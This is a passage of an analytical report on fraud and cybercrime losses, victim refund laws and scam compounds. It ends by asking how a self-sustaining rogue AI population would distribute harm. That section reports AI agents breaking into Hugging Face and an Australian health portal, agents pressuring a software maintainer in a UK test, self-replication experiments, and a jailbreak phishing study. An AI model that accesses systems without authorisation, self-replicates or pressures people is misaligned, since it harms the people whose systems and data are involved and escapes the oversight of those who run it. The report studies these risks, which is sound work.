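Official figures, by contrast, understate losses because most victims never appear in them. India's home ministry told parliament that people reported losing about 228 billion rupees to cyber fraud in 2024, three times as much as in 2023. That is about $2.7 billion, or 0.07% of GDP, the same share as the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. India's national hotline tries to stop payments before the thief withdraws the money, which gives victims a good reason to report quickly. Greater use of the hotline may explain part of the threefold rise.

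Nigeria's banks and other financial institutions recorded fraud losses of 52.26 billion naira in 2024, according to Nairametrics' *Nigeria's financial sector suffers N52.26 billion loss to fraud in 2024* (2025). Crump's *Fraud follows fintech* converts this to $32 million, about 0.01% of GDP. The total in naira was 4.5 times as high as in 2020, but the currency lost most of its value against the dollar over that period, and the 2020 losses were also worth about $30 million at the exchange rates of the time. Nigerian prices more than doubled over the same years, so losses probably came closer to doubling after adjusting for inflation.

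The fairest comparison uses estimates that try to include unreported losses. The IPA figures for Kenya and Uganda fall within the FTC's range for American consumers in 2024, which is 0.1% to 0.7% of GDP. They are also close to GovAI's worldwide estimate for individuals, about 0.18% of output, although GovAI extrapolated from British and American surveys. The evidence therefore doesn't show that poorer countries lose a larger share of national income.

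For individual victims, the difference is much clearer. The median loss in the FTC's 2017 survey was $100, or about 2% of a typical American household's monthly income at the time. The Ugandan median was 23%. The two surveys cover different kinds of fraud, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than ten to one.

Both results can be true because a few very large losses make up most of the American total, and few Ugandans have enough money to lose that much. Kenyan victims lost an average of about $65 over the year, roughly three times the median loss from a single fraud, while the mean loss for older Americans was 24 times the median. Kenyan losses are therefore probably less concentrated, with many people each losing money they can't easily spare.

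### How far small balances protect people

Small balances limit how much a thief can take, which makes their owners less attractive targets. In Uganda, the people who reported the most fraud attempts were urban, better educated and less poor. A criminal who calls people one at a time and takes $22 from each successful fraud needs cheap labour or a high success rate, unless software makes the calls almost free.

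A small balance does less to limit a victim's losses when people can borrow by phone. A thief who controls the victim's number may be able to borrow in the victim's name, so the loss can exceed the balance. About 57% of the Ugandan respondents had taken a mobile loan, and around 40% of the Kenyans used an overdraft service.

Some frauds also target people because they are short of money. INTERPOL describes unlicensed apps in West and Central Africa that collected personal data while offering small loans, then used automated calls and threats of public exposure to demand repayment. In Kenya, 6% of users had lost money to a fraudulent finance app in the past year.

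Organisations in poorer countries may attract fewer intruders for similar reasons. South Africa, which is in the region INTERPOL describes as Africa's most digitally advanced, had 92% of the African ransomware detections that the security company TrendAI recorded in 2025. But detections depend partly on where a company has customers. Cabo Verde, with about half a million people, had 16,997 detections, while Nigeria, with more than 200 million, had 5,822. A few infected networks could explain Cabo Verde's count, but Nigeria's seems too low to reflect the risk there. The detections support the idea that intruders prefer richer targets, but they don't measure how much safer poorer places are.

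### Does fraud drive people out of digital finance?

Press reports often say that fraud threatens financial inclusion. Nairametrics' *Rising cases of digital fraud threaten Nigeria's financial inclusion goals* (2024) describes a man who lost 1.5 million naira he had saved over three years, and claims that many Nigerians now hesitate to open accounts. CGAP's *Fraud in Mobile Financial Services* (2017) warned that uncontrolled fraud could reduce the gains from financial inclusion.

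In the IPA surveys, 7% of Ugandan fraud victims and 3% of Kenyan victims stopped using the service entirely, while about nine in ten became more careful. Since 22% of Ugandan users had ever lost money, about 1.5% of users quit the service because of fraud. Far more Ugandans, about 47%, had stopped using a particular payment provider at some point, mainly because they had lost access to their account.

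These figures must understate how many people stop using digital finance, because interviewers questioned only people who had used it in the past year. Someone who lost everything in 2022 and went back to cash could not take part. The surveys also miss people who decided against opening an account because a relative had been robbed. Phone companies could produce a better estimate by comparing victims' transactions before and after a fraud with those of similar customers.

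How a provider handles a complaint may matter as much as the fraud. The next table shows the share of complainants who changed, reduced or stopped their use of digital finance afterwards. The complaints cover other problems as well as fraud. The last two rows come from Innovations for Poverty Action's *Tanzania 2025 Financial Consumer Protection Survey* (2026) and *Philippines 2025 Financial Consumer Protection Survey* (2026).

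| | Satisfied with the outcome | Dissatisfied with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 10% | 31% |
| Uganda | 16% | 36% |
| Tanzania | 19% | 54% |
| Philippines | 29% | 42% |

In all four countries, dissatisfied complainants were more likely than satisfied ones to change their habits. They had probably also lost more money, so better complaint handling might not close the whole gap.

Few victims stop using mobile money after a fraud, but many may stay because they can't manage without it, even though they no longer trust it. In both Kenya and Uganda, 72% of victims lost confidence after the fraud, compared with about one in six in England and Wales, although the surveys asked about it differently. One company has nearly the whole Kenyan mobile money market, and a person who gives up mobile money may have trouble receiving wages or sending money to relatives.

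### Police and courts

Most African police forces are poorly equipped to investigate these crimes. INTERPOL surveyed its 49 African member countries about 2025, and 36 answered. Of these, 94% lacked adequate digital forensics tools and 78% reported insufficient budgets and specialist staff. Only 17% had a cybercrime unit with more than 100 people, and many units had fewer than ten. A year earlier, INTERPOL (2025) reported that 90% of African countries needed significant improvement in policing or prosecution. Police forces have a reason to say they need more money, but a unit of fewer than ten people is small.

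There are far more victims than any such unit could handle. If 14% of Kenya's 30.8 million users lose money in a year, there are about 4.3 million victims. A unit of 100 officers, each closing 100 cases a year, would deal with 10,000 of them, or about one in 430. An investigator's daily wage may also exceed the $19 that a typical victim lost. For small frauds, prevention by phone companies, such as checking who is asking for a new SIM card, is more promising than investigation. Tanzania reported a 19% fall in mobile fraud attempts after it enforced SIM registration more strictly, although other measures may have contributed.

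The law also slows investigations. INTERPOL found that 83% of the countries that answered its survey had a dedicated cybercrime law, while the rest relied on older provisions or were still drafting one. Phone companies often refuse to hand over SIM-swap records without a court order, which can take weeks, but a thief needs only minutes to withdraw money from an agent. In the same survey, 89% of countries named cross-border cooperation as the biggest barrier to successful investigations. This also matters to victims in rich countries, because many offenders in South Africa and Nigeria use business email compromise against American and European companies.

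Cooperation sometimes prevents or reverses losses. When offenders tried to divert $7.9 million from a petroleum company in Senegal, the authorities froze the receiving account in time. In Ghana, investigators decrypted 30 terabytes of data that ransomware had locked. But elsewhere, two-thirds of agencies reported that ransomware victims could not recover their files.

With so few investigators, one large case can change a continent's statistics. According to INTERPOL, reported cybercrime losses in Africa rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, and identified victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. But a single network dismantled in Zambia in 2025 accounted for about $300 million and 60,000 victims. If the 2025 totals include that case, losses excluding it fell slightly, to about $184 million, and the number of victims fell by almost a quarter, to about 27,000. INTERPOL also states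 that 55% of cybercrime cases involved AI, but this appears to be the share of countries that saw such cases "occasionally" or "frequently".

### Forced labour in scam compounds

Weak policing also allows criminals to hold people captive and force them to commit fraud. A typical victim answers an advertisement for a well-paid job in customer service or computing, often abroad. When the recruit arrives, guards take their passport and demand repayment of a supposed debt for travel and housing. The recruit must then spend long days writing to strangers, often for a romance or cryptocurrency investment scam. Recruits may be beaten if they miss their targets, and their families may have to pay a ransom to free them.

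The largest known scam compounds are in South-East Asia. In 2023 the UN human rights office cited estimates that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia might be in forced scam work. These numbers are rough because nobody can survey the compounds, and some workers go willingly and stay for the pay. But if even half of the 220,000 were captives, and each was held for six months, they lost a combined 55,000 years of freedom. Financial totals omit this loss because they count only the money taken from the scams' targets.

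Compounds also exist in Africa. In INTERPOL's survey, 72% of countries reported scam centres on their territory, including 14% that called them only "slightly present" and 25% that called them "very" or "extremely" present. The survey measured perceptions, and not all scam centres use forced labour, so it can't show how many Africans are held in them.

Police who raid a scam compound may find it hard to tell captives from criminals, because both have been defrauding people. Freed workers can be prosecuted for scams they committed under threat, or deported with debts still unpaid. Careful interviews can identify trafficking victims, but small police units often lack the trained staff and interpreters needed to conduct them.

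Some people help fraudsters without knowing it. In one form of money muling, a fake employer hires a "financial agent" to receive money in a personal account and pass it on. The account owner in the Missouri property fraud also moved money this way, under orders from other scammers. In a survey that INTERPOL cites, 77% of African respondents with experience of fraud had heard of money muling, but only 12% understood its legal consequences.

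### An attack on a small state

In April 2022 the ransomware group Conti broke into the computers of Costa Rica's finance ministry and demanded $10 million. Costa Rica, a country of about five million people that the World Bank then classed as upper-middle-income, refused to pay. The ministry lost its online tax and customs systems for about two months, and customs officers went back to paper. The outage also disrupted public payrolls, so thousands of teachers received the wrong pay or none. President Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on 8 May, the day he took office.

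At the end of May a second attack, using ransomware called Hive, hit the social security fund, which runs nearly all the public hospitals. Staff shut down the digital medical records, and tens of thousands of patients missed appointments. Patients had fewer alternatives than they would after an attack on a single hospital, when they can often go to another nearby.

The attacks could cause an emergency in Costa Rica without costing a large share of its GDP. The economy produced roughly $69 billion in 2022, or $190 million a day, so a cost of 1% of GDP would equal more than three and a half days of the country's entire output. Costa Rica imports about $20 billion of goods a year, so roughly $3.3 billion had to pass through customs in two months. If delays and storage added 5% to the cost of those goods, importers paid an extra $165 million, or about 0.2% of GDP. Counting the goods themselves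 as lost, when they had only arrived late, would raise the estimate to almost 5% of GDP.

A comparable attack on Nigeria's customs service in August 2025 cost an estimated $18 million in storage fees, according to INTERPOL. That is less than 0.01% of Nigeria's GDP, but a trader whose only container sits in port for weeks may have nothing to sell.

Costa Rica also needed outside help to recover. Spain and several technology companies provided tools and specialists, and the United States later promised $25 million, or about $5 per resident, to strengthen the country's defences. A rich country can usually move experts between ministries or hire them at home, but a small state may not have enough for two emergencies at once. It also can't count on the same outside help if several neighbours are attacked in the same month.

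## Who must absorb the loss: the victim, the bank or the state?

Who bears the loss from a bank fraud depends on the country's law and on who sent the money. Suppose a caller posing as a bank's fraud department tells a customer that her account is at risk, and $20,000 leaves it. If the caller persuaded her to send the money to a "safe" account, she will probably never get it back in the United States, but in Britain she will usually recover nearly all of it. If the caller obtained her login and sent the money himself, an American bank will often have to refund her too.

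### American consumers

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, the federal rule that implements it, protect consumers against unauthorised transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if someone else starts it without the customer's permission and she gets no benefit from it. If she tells the bank within two business days of learning about the theft, she loses at most $50. If she waits longer, she can lose up to $500. Her liability is unlimited only for thefts that occur more than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing the first one.

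These limits apply even if the customer was careless, for example by writing her PIN on her card or reading a security code to a caller who then made the transfer. But a customer who is tricked into entering the transfer herself has no right to a refund under Regulation E, however convincing the lie. The losses of two victims of the same caller can therefore differ by $19,950.

Regulation E has traditionally excluded wire transfers, a common way to send sums as large as $20,000. New York's attorney general challenged that exclusion in a 2024 lawsuit against Citibank, arguing that consumers who lose money through online wires deserve the regulation's protection.

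Congress has given financial firms more power to stop payments, without making them refund those they let through. In November 2026 it passed a bill that allows mutual fund companies to delay a suspicious withdrawal by a customer aged 65 or over for up to 15 business days, and for another 10 if the suspicion remains (UA.News' *US Congress approves bill to protect older investors*).

### American firms

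Regulation E doesn't protect businesses. Their wire transfers fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. Like the kitchen fitter, a firm bears the loss if it falls for a false invoice and sends the $20,000 itself.

The firm may bear the loss even when a thief sends the money. Under Article 4A, the bank can treat a thief's order as the firm's own if the bank and the firm had agreed on a security procedure, the procedure was commercially reasonable, and the bank followed it in good faith. To decide whether the procedure was reasonable, a court considers the firm's wishes, the size and frequency of its usual payments, the other procedures the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. The firm can still recover its money if it proves that the thief did not get in through the firm's staff or systems, but thieves often do get in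 that way.

Two court cases show how this test works. In 2009 thieves took more than $500,000 from Patco, a building company in Maine. Its bank's software flagged the payments as highly unusual, but nobody there acted on the warnings, and in 2012 an appeals court ruled that the bank's security was not commercially reasonable. Choice Escrow, a Missouri firm that handled property sales, lost $440,000 in 2010. It had refused its bank's offer to require two employees to approve each payment, so in 2014 another appeals court left it with the loss. A small firm that turns down two-person approval because it has only one bookkeeper may be accepting the whole risk without realising it.

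Article 4A also lets the receiving bank rely on the account number alone, unless it actually knows that the name and number don't match. Someone paying a false invoice can therefore name the real supplier and still send the money to the thief.

### Britain's compulsory refunds

Since 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised payment fraud. If a customer loses £15,000 (about $20,000), her bank can deduct an excess of up to £100. If it deducts the full £100, it pays her £14,900 and collects half of that from the bank that received the money. Before the rule, the receiving bank had little financial reason to look for thieves among its customers, because the victims banked elsewhere.

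The scheme covers individuals, small charities and firms with fewer than ten employees, so the ten-person kitchen fitter would not be covered. A bank can refuse to refund a customer who took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent. If the customer was vulnerable to that particular scam, the bank cannot refuse because of negligence or deduct the excess. The scheme also excludes ordinary disputes over poor goods and claims made more than 13 months after the payment. It does not cover card payments, international transfers or cryptocurrency (Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*).

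The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which designed the scheme, reports that victims got back £316 million in the first 18 months, or 88% of the money in qualifying claims. Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days. But only about 301,500 of the 438,300 claims qualified, so nearly a third carried no right to a refund under the scheme.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator, found that firms refunded 65% of all money lost to APP scams, including most losses outside the reimbursement scheme, up from 54% before the scheme. The regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* gives a refund rate of 97%, but that covers only claims within the scheme, so it isn't comparable with the 54%.

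A victim's chance of a refund still depends on the bank. Before the rule, refund rates at the 14 largest banking groups differed by as much as 61 percentage points, according to Payment Expert (2026). After the rule, Frontier Economics found rates from 21% to 94%, though it used a different sample of firms and some of the data were unreliable. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims because the customer had not been careful enough, while others never gave that reason.

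The scheme gives the least protection against the losses most likely to ruin someone. It limits refunds to £85,000 per claim, down from the £415,000 that the regulator first planned. Someone who loses £240,000, close to the average for older Americans who reported six-figure losses, is entitled to about a third of it. More than 99% of qualifying claims are below the limit, but almost 3,000 claims in 18 months could still exceed it. Some banks choose to refund more than the scheme requires.

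The exclusion of cryptocurrency may matter more. In a typical fake-platform scam, the victim first buys cryptocurrency at a genuine exchange, using an account in their own name, and then sends it to the thief. Neither step qualifies for reimbursement. Losses through such exchanges rose from roughly £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025.

Many investment victims also discover the fraud too late to claim. Refundee, which helps victims make claims, told Frontier Economics that its investment cases took up to 18 months on average to be reported, past the 13-month deadline. Its clients may be slower to report than other victims, but the Payment Systems Regulator plans to discuss the deadline with banks and consumer groups. The regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation for December 2026 and a decision for May 2027.

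### Do refunds make customers careless?

The main objection to compulsory refunds is that they make people careless and attract false claims, so every customer ends up paying higher charges.

British evidence so far suggests the effect is not large. Frontier Economics estimates that the value of these scams fell by 21%, or £73 million a year, between 2023 and the scheme's first year. Scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700. Banks rejected about 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, and 0.5% by value because the claim was false.

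Each of these figures has weaknesses. Banks told Frontier Economics that they struggle to prove carelessness even when they suspect it, so a low rejection rate doesn't show that customers are careful. The number of scam payments rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly in low-value purchase scams. Carelessness would probably appear there first, but thieves were also splitting their demands into smaller payments. A *Joint response from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator* reports 15% fewer claims in the first nine months than a year earlier, but the regulator also says that claims kept rising for several months after that.

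Only 24% of consumers knew about the scheme in January 2025, so its first year was a weak test of whether refunds make people careless. The result could change as more people learn about the scheme. Even then, a refund would not spare victims the fear and shame of being deceived. Americans have also had strong protection against unauthorised transfers for decades, whether or not they were careful.

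Refunds also change how banks behave. The five firms whose customers had received the most stolen money as a share of total payments cut that share by 52% to 94%. The five with the lowest shares cut theirs by at most 23%. Frontier Economics takes this as evidence that making receiving banks pay reduced fraud. Some of the difference may come from firms returning to normal after an unusually bad 2023, and no banks were exempt from the rule to serve as a comparison. Still, banks said in interviews that the rule had led them to do more against fraud, and cuts of up to 94% are too large to dismiss as chance.

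The cost to other customers looks small. Total refunds did not rise, because banks refunded a larger share of a smaller amount of fraud. Banks' other costs, mostly for prevention, rose by between £44 million and £56 million a year, or about £1 per British adult if banks passed it all on. Most firms' refund costs fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but one firm's rose by 2.6% of revenue, so small or growing firms could find the rule much harder to afford.

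Whether the scheme saves more than it costs depends on how much fraud moved elsewhere. The £73 million fall exceeds banks' extra costs by £17 million to £29 million. But scams that send money abroad, which the scheme excludes, grew by £39 million a year. If the rule caused all of that growth, the net result would lie between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. That range includes a benefit of £18 million from a likely fall in scams that victims had not yet reported. These totals leave out the distress that prevention avoids. They also give no extra weight to losses that fall on one person instead of on millions of bank customers, although sparing individuals such losses is the strongest reason for refunds.

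### Phone companies and platforms

Banks complain that they pay for frauds that begin elsewhere. About 69% of British scams start on online platforms, and these account for 30% of losses. Another 12% start with calls or texts, and these account for 31% of losses. Singapore and Australia have extended legal duties to some of the companies that carry these scams, but neither country guarantees victims a refund.

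Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect in December 2024. It covers phishing, in which a victim enters login details on a fake site and the thief uses them to make a payment. Banks must, for example, send payment alerts, let customers freeze their own accounts, and block risky transactions for 12 hours after someone sets up a new security token. Phone companies must filter suspicious texts. If the bank failed in any of its duties, it pays the whole loss. If only the phone company failed, the phone company pays. If neither failed, the victim pays. The framework does not cover transfers that customers make themselves, and it puts no share of the loss on online platforms, which have separate duties to act against scams.

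Australia passed its Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. Once the government designates an industry, such as banking, phone services or digital platforms, companies in it have duties to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, and face large fines for breaching them. Victims can seek compensation from any company that broke its duties, even if they made the transfer themselves. Unlike British victims, they have to show that a company did something wrong, which is hard when the evidence is in the company's own records.

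The table shows who bears the $20,000 under each set of rules if nobody recovers the money. For Australia, it assumes that the new duties are in force.

| Rules | The victim makes the transfer | A thief makes it with stolen login details |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer, Regulation E | Victim | Bank, except for $50 if the victim reports promptly |
| US firm, Article 4A | Firm | Usually the firm, if the bank's security was reasonable and the bank followed it |
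| UK consumer | The two banks, except for up to £100 | Bank, unless the victim was grossly negligent |
| Singapore consumer | Victim | Bank or phone company if it failed in a duty, otherwise the victim |
| Australian consumer | Victim, unless a company failed in a duty | Bank, unless it proves that the victim failed to protect a passcode |

The rules in Singapore and Australia give companies a reason to meet their duties, but a company that has met them has less reason to prevent the remaining fraud. Britain's rules give banks a reason to prevent every loss they would have to refund, but they give platforms no such reason. A scheme could combine the two approaches by guaranteeing the victim a refund from the bank, then letting the bank recover part of it from a platform or phone company that had failed in its duties.

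### Stolen food benefits

The poorest Americans have had weaker protection than bank customers against theft by card copying. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) pays food benefits onto a card that works like a debit card at the supermarket. Most of these cards have a magnetic stripe but no chip, so a thief can hide a device in the card reader, copy the card and empty the account when the next month's benefits arrive.

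Suppose two shoppers use the same tampered card reader, and the thief takes $500 from each. The shopper with a bank card reports the theft the next day and loses at most $50. The shopper with a SNAP card can lose all $500, because Congress excluded means-tested state benefits from the Electronic Fund Transfer Act in 1996. The SNAP shopper's household may already be close to the poverty line, where almost any loss causes hardship. She could not have seen the device, so a refund is unlikely to make her careless.

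Congress filled this gap from October 2022 by using federal money to replace stolen benefits, up to two months' worth at a time and at most twice a year. But it let that support expire, and benefits stolen after 20 December 2024 no longer qualified. After that, families were repaid only if their state used its own funds. California and a few other states have started to issue cards with chips, which are much harder to copy.

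### Tax on stolen savings

Until 2018, Americans could generally deduct the value of stolen property from their taxable income. A 2017 law limited that deduction to losses from declared disasters, and Congress made the limit permanent in 2025. Victims of investment scams can often still deduct their losses, because they were trying to make a profit, but victims of romance and impersonation scams generally can't (IBTimes UK's *Lost Money to a Scam?*).

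The rule does the most damage to victims who owe income tax on money they withdrew from a retirement account. Suppose a single retired person with $50,000 of other income withdraws $320,000 in one year and sends it to someone posing as a government agent. At 2026 rates, the withdrawal adds nearly $90,000 to that year's federal tax bill. A victim under 59½ would usually also owe a 10% penalty.

The Tax Relief for Fraud Victims Act would restore the deduction for losses above 10% of a victim's income and waive the penalty. The retired person's extra tax would fall from nearly $90,000 to about $10,000. But a single person with a total income of $90,000 who lost $20,000 could deduct only about $10,900, which is less than the $16,100 standard deduction she could take anyway. She would save nothing from this part of the bill unless she had other large deductions, such as mortgage interest.

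H.R. 9500 would make taxpayers bear part of the loss by giving fraud victims a tax deduction. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of H.R. 9500, the "Tax Relief for Fraud Victims Act"* (2026) estimates the cost at $6.5 billion over ten years, or a little over $2 per adult a year. That estimate is for an earlier version of the bill. The version the House passed also covers losses back to 2021, so it would presumably cost more. A deduction is worth most to people with high taxable incomes and nothing to families that owe no income tax, including many SNAP families.

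The House passed the bill by 408 votes to 17 in September 2026, the same month that President Trump signed an extension of tax relief for disaster victims (Cohn, 2026, *Trump signs bill extending tax relief to disaster victims*). By 13 November the Senate had not acted, although 52 organisations had urged it to (Almazora, 2026, *CFP Board, coalition press Senate on fraud victim tax relief*). A government funding deal due by 11 December could carry tax measures, according to Legal 500's *Post-Election Tax Outlook* (2026), but Democrats may prefer to wait until they take the majority. If the Senate doesn't pass the bill before the new Congress begins in January 2027, supporters will have to start again in the House.

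## Would a nuisance-level rogue AI population be intolerable for some groups?

Nobody has yet found a rogue AI population that sustains itself. METR described the scenario in 2024 and found no decisive barrier to it. Since then, AI agents have broken into outside organisations' systems without permission, but in the best-known cases a company or research institute was running them. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still treats full escape as hypothetical, though perhaps close.

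In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published experiments in which fairly small models completed many of the tasks needed for self-replication but could not reliably complete the whole process. Anthropic said such models might do so by the end of the year if they kept improving at their past rate, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said the likelihood of AI models spreading by themselves was unknown, but neither zero nor guaranteed.

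METR (2026) found that AI agents performed much worse on challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating opponents. A population with those weaknesses would have trouble surviving a determined effort to remove it. But according to *Az Anthropic szerint hónapokra lehetünk attól, hogy az AI önállóan terjedjen* (2026), from the Hungarian news site 444, Anthropic's researchers wrote that people should also prepare for a world where they can no longer get rid of self-replicating AIs.

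Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that a swarm of more capable agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. That would be far worse than a nuisance, since even $300 billion is about 14 times the losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2025. A doubling of those losses would be a better test of the nuisance scenario.

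### Who the incidents of 2026 harmed

The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026 and exposed a limited amount of private data, along with login details for its internal messaging. OpenAI said that customer data and the service were unaffected. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* that the agents also reached at least 12 other websites. Hugging Face could investigate the attack on its own systems, but a small wiki may have only a few volunteers to investigate one.

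On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. It reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By comparison, a 2024 attack on the prescription service MediSecure exposed the data of about 12.9 million Australians and eventually pushed the company into administration.

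The delay in reporting the breach is more worrying than the damage it caused. The government's systems did not detect the breach, and OpenAI did not report it until 10 September, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). If the agent had taken patient records, patients would have gone 12 weeks without knowing.

Agents also pressured the maintainer of an open-source software project during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The maintainer refused, and the institute reported no real-world harm (Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026)). Many open-source maintainers are unpaid, so this kind of pressure can fall on someone with no security team or employer to turn to.

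Chinese agents have behaved in similar ways. Researchers found a group of them running on Tencent's cloud platform but found no evidence that they had accessed private systems. Tencent said the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models, according to Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots*.

These cases are a poor guide to whom a self-sustaining population would harm, because the agents were mostly trying to answer questions or do well in tests. A self-sustaining population would need money to pay for its computing.

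### AI in today's fraud

The FBI's figures for 2025 were the first to give AI its own section. The FBI received 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. People aged 60 and over made 3,143 of these complaints and lost $352.5 million, according to HCSK's *Study Maps America's Elder Fraud Landscape* (2026), a press release from a non-profit that works on scams against older people.

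Older people bore 39% of the AI-related losses, close to their 37% share of all losses reported to the FBI. Their average loss per AI-related complaint was about $112,000, nearly three times their average for all complaints. The type of scam probably explains much of that gap. Investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI, made up $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

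The FBI says its AI figures may be too low, since a victim may never learn that software wrote the messages or imitated the voice on the phone. The AI label could also include scams that didn't use AI, because someone might mention it in a complaint only because a fake trading platform advertised a nonexistent "AI trading system". Even where criminals did use AI, they might have taken the money without it. The label doesn't identify AI systems acting outside human control, so $893 million is not an estimate of what a rogue population would take.

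Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested AI-written phishing on older people. They sent 268 emails to 108 volunteers in California, and 12 people, or 11%, clicked on a link. With so few volunteers, the result is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 18%.

Heiding and Lermen describe these 12 people as "compromised", but the links led only to a page explaining the study, and one of the emails offered just a free coffee. Many people who would click on such a link would not send their savings to a stranger. The study also had no human-written emails and no younger volunteers, so it can't show that AI makes phishing more effective or that older people are easier to deceive. However, the volunteers knew they were taking part in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful than usual.

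One of the people who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the payment.

### Whom a doubling of losses would hit

A doubling would raise the losses reported to the FBI from $20.9 billion to $41.8 billion a year, or about 0.14% of GDP, whoever the new victims are. The table shows four ways to divide the additional $20.9 billion among victims. The $2,500 loss and the 1,000 large companies are assumptions, and the other two rows use the FBI's average losses.

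| Who bears the additional loss | Number of new losses | Average loss | Compared with the victim's means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's mix of victims | 1 million | $20,700 | Varies widely |
| Americans living on $20,000 a year | 8.4 million | $2,500 | 42% of the $6,000 a year above the poverty line |
| Small firms, through email fraud | 170,000 | $123,000 | 6% of revenue for a firm that takes in $2 million |
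| Companies with revenue of $10 billion | 1,000 | $20.9 million | 0.2% of revenue |

If rogue AI doubled fraud losses and the added losses fell on the same groups in the same proportions as today, the number of people over 60 who report losing more than $100,000 would rise from 12,444 a year to about 24,900. This assumes that the number of victims doubles rather than the amount each one loses, which is more realistic because many victims already lose most of what a thief can reach.

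An older American's yearly chance of reporting such a loss would rise from about 1.6 in 10,000 to 3.1 in 10,000. Over the 20 years after turning 60, the chance of reporting one would be about 0.6%. If only 10% to 50% of such losses reach the FBI, the chance of suffering one over those 20 years would be between about 1% and 6%. Most older people would still avoid such a loss, but at the upper end many would know someone who hadn't.

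Hospitals would also suffer under this assumption. If ransomware attacks doubled, estimated deaths among Medicare patients already in attacked hospitals would rise from about 12 a year to 24. Harm could grow faster than the number of attacks, because patients depend on nearby hospitals still working. If attacks strike at random, doubling them makes it four times as likely that two particular neighbouring hospitals are out of service at once. Such simultaneous outages would still be very rare, but copies of the same AI system might not strike at random.

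The AI-related complaints give this assumption some support, since older people's share of the losses in them is close to their share of losses overall. But human criminals presumably chose most of those victims, and an AI population might choose differently.

The main reason to expect more harm to poorer people is that cheap labour makes even a $22 theft worth an hour's effort. In *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario, 70% of rogue AIs focus on earning money. A destructive minority attacks targets that are poorly defended because human attackers ignore them, such as disaster relief operations, and less developed countries suffer most. A story isn't evidence that this would happen, but the reasoning about weak defences is sound. Anthropic's researchers also expect devices in homes and small businesses to be at risk first.

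If poorer people are the targets, losses could become intolerable for them without doubling the FBI's total for the United States. If a million people on $20,000 a year each lost $2,500, the loss would be enough to count as a source of hardship under WHO's test, but it would raise the FBI's total by only 12%. In Kenya, another $280 million would double the estimated losses of people who use digital finance, and the share who lose money each year might rise from 14% to 28%. The same sum would raise the FBI's total by 1.3%, which is less than it changes in an ordinary year.

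But poor people don't have much to steal. Raising $20.9 billion would take about 950 million thefts of $22 each. An AI population that has to pay for computing would probably pursue richer victims too, and take small sums from poorer ones when doing so costs almost nothing.

Companies have the most money, and some have the computing power a rogue population would need. If the whole additional loss came from business email compromise, losses from that crime would rise nearly eightfold. Large companies could absorb this easily. If they passed all of it on to customers, it would cost about $77 per American adult, spread so thinly that few people would notice.

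Losses that fell only on large companies would be the easiest to tolerate, provided those companies kept operating. Small firms like the kitchen fitter could not absorb losses as easily. An attack on a large company can also ruin other firms that don't appear in the loss figures. The shutdown at Jaguar Land Rover, for example, threatened to ruin its suppliers.

### Would AI-based defence reach the weakest?

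Defenders can use AI as well, and it could help small organisations most. In the earlier example, fixed costs made security nearly six times as expensive per employee for a firm of ten as for a firm of a thousand. If an AI system did most of the work behind the fixed cost and cut it from $10,000 a year to $2,000, the small firm would pay twice as much per employee as the large one.

But price is only one obstacle. Two-factor authentication is often free, yet fewer than half of British micro firms require it. Warnings also help only if someone acts on them, and nobody at Patco's bank did. A village charity could receive good warnings from an AI system and not read them until the weekend.

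Old equipment also limits what a defender can do. The Australian portal was dated, and the minister responsible has asked for its data to be moved to a newer, better-protected platform. A rural hospital may have to wait years for the money to make a similar move.

Protecting people by default looks much more promising. The retired doctor's bank stopped the payment without him having to buy anything or recognise the scam. Banks, phone companies and email providers can protect millions of customers at once, including people who know nothing about security. They have the strongest reason to do so where they must share the losses, as British banks now do.

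Governments and AI companies would also have to decide which rogue systems to remove first. In *Rogue Replication Timeline*, they concentrate on the systems that do the most damage, while American AI helps US allies and Chinese AI helps China's partners. This is a sensible way to reduce total damage, but it could allow a system that steals $20 at a time from people in a non-aligned country to run for years.

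I expect AI would narrow the gap in defence where a bank or phone company supplies defences automatically, and widen it where each organisation has to choose, install and supervise its own. Small charities and poorly funded hospitals depend heavily on defences they have to manage themselves.

### The case for judging by the total

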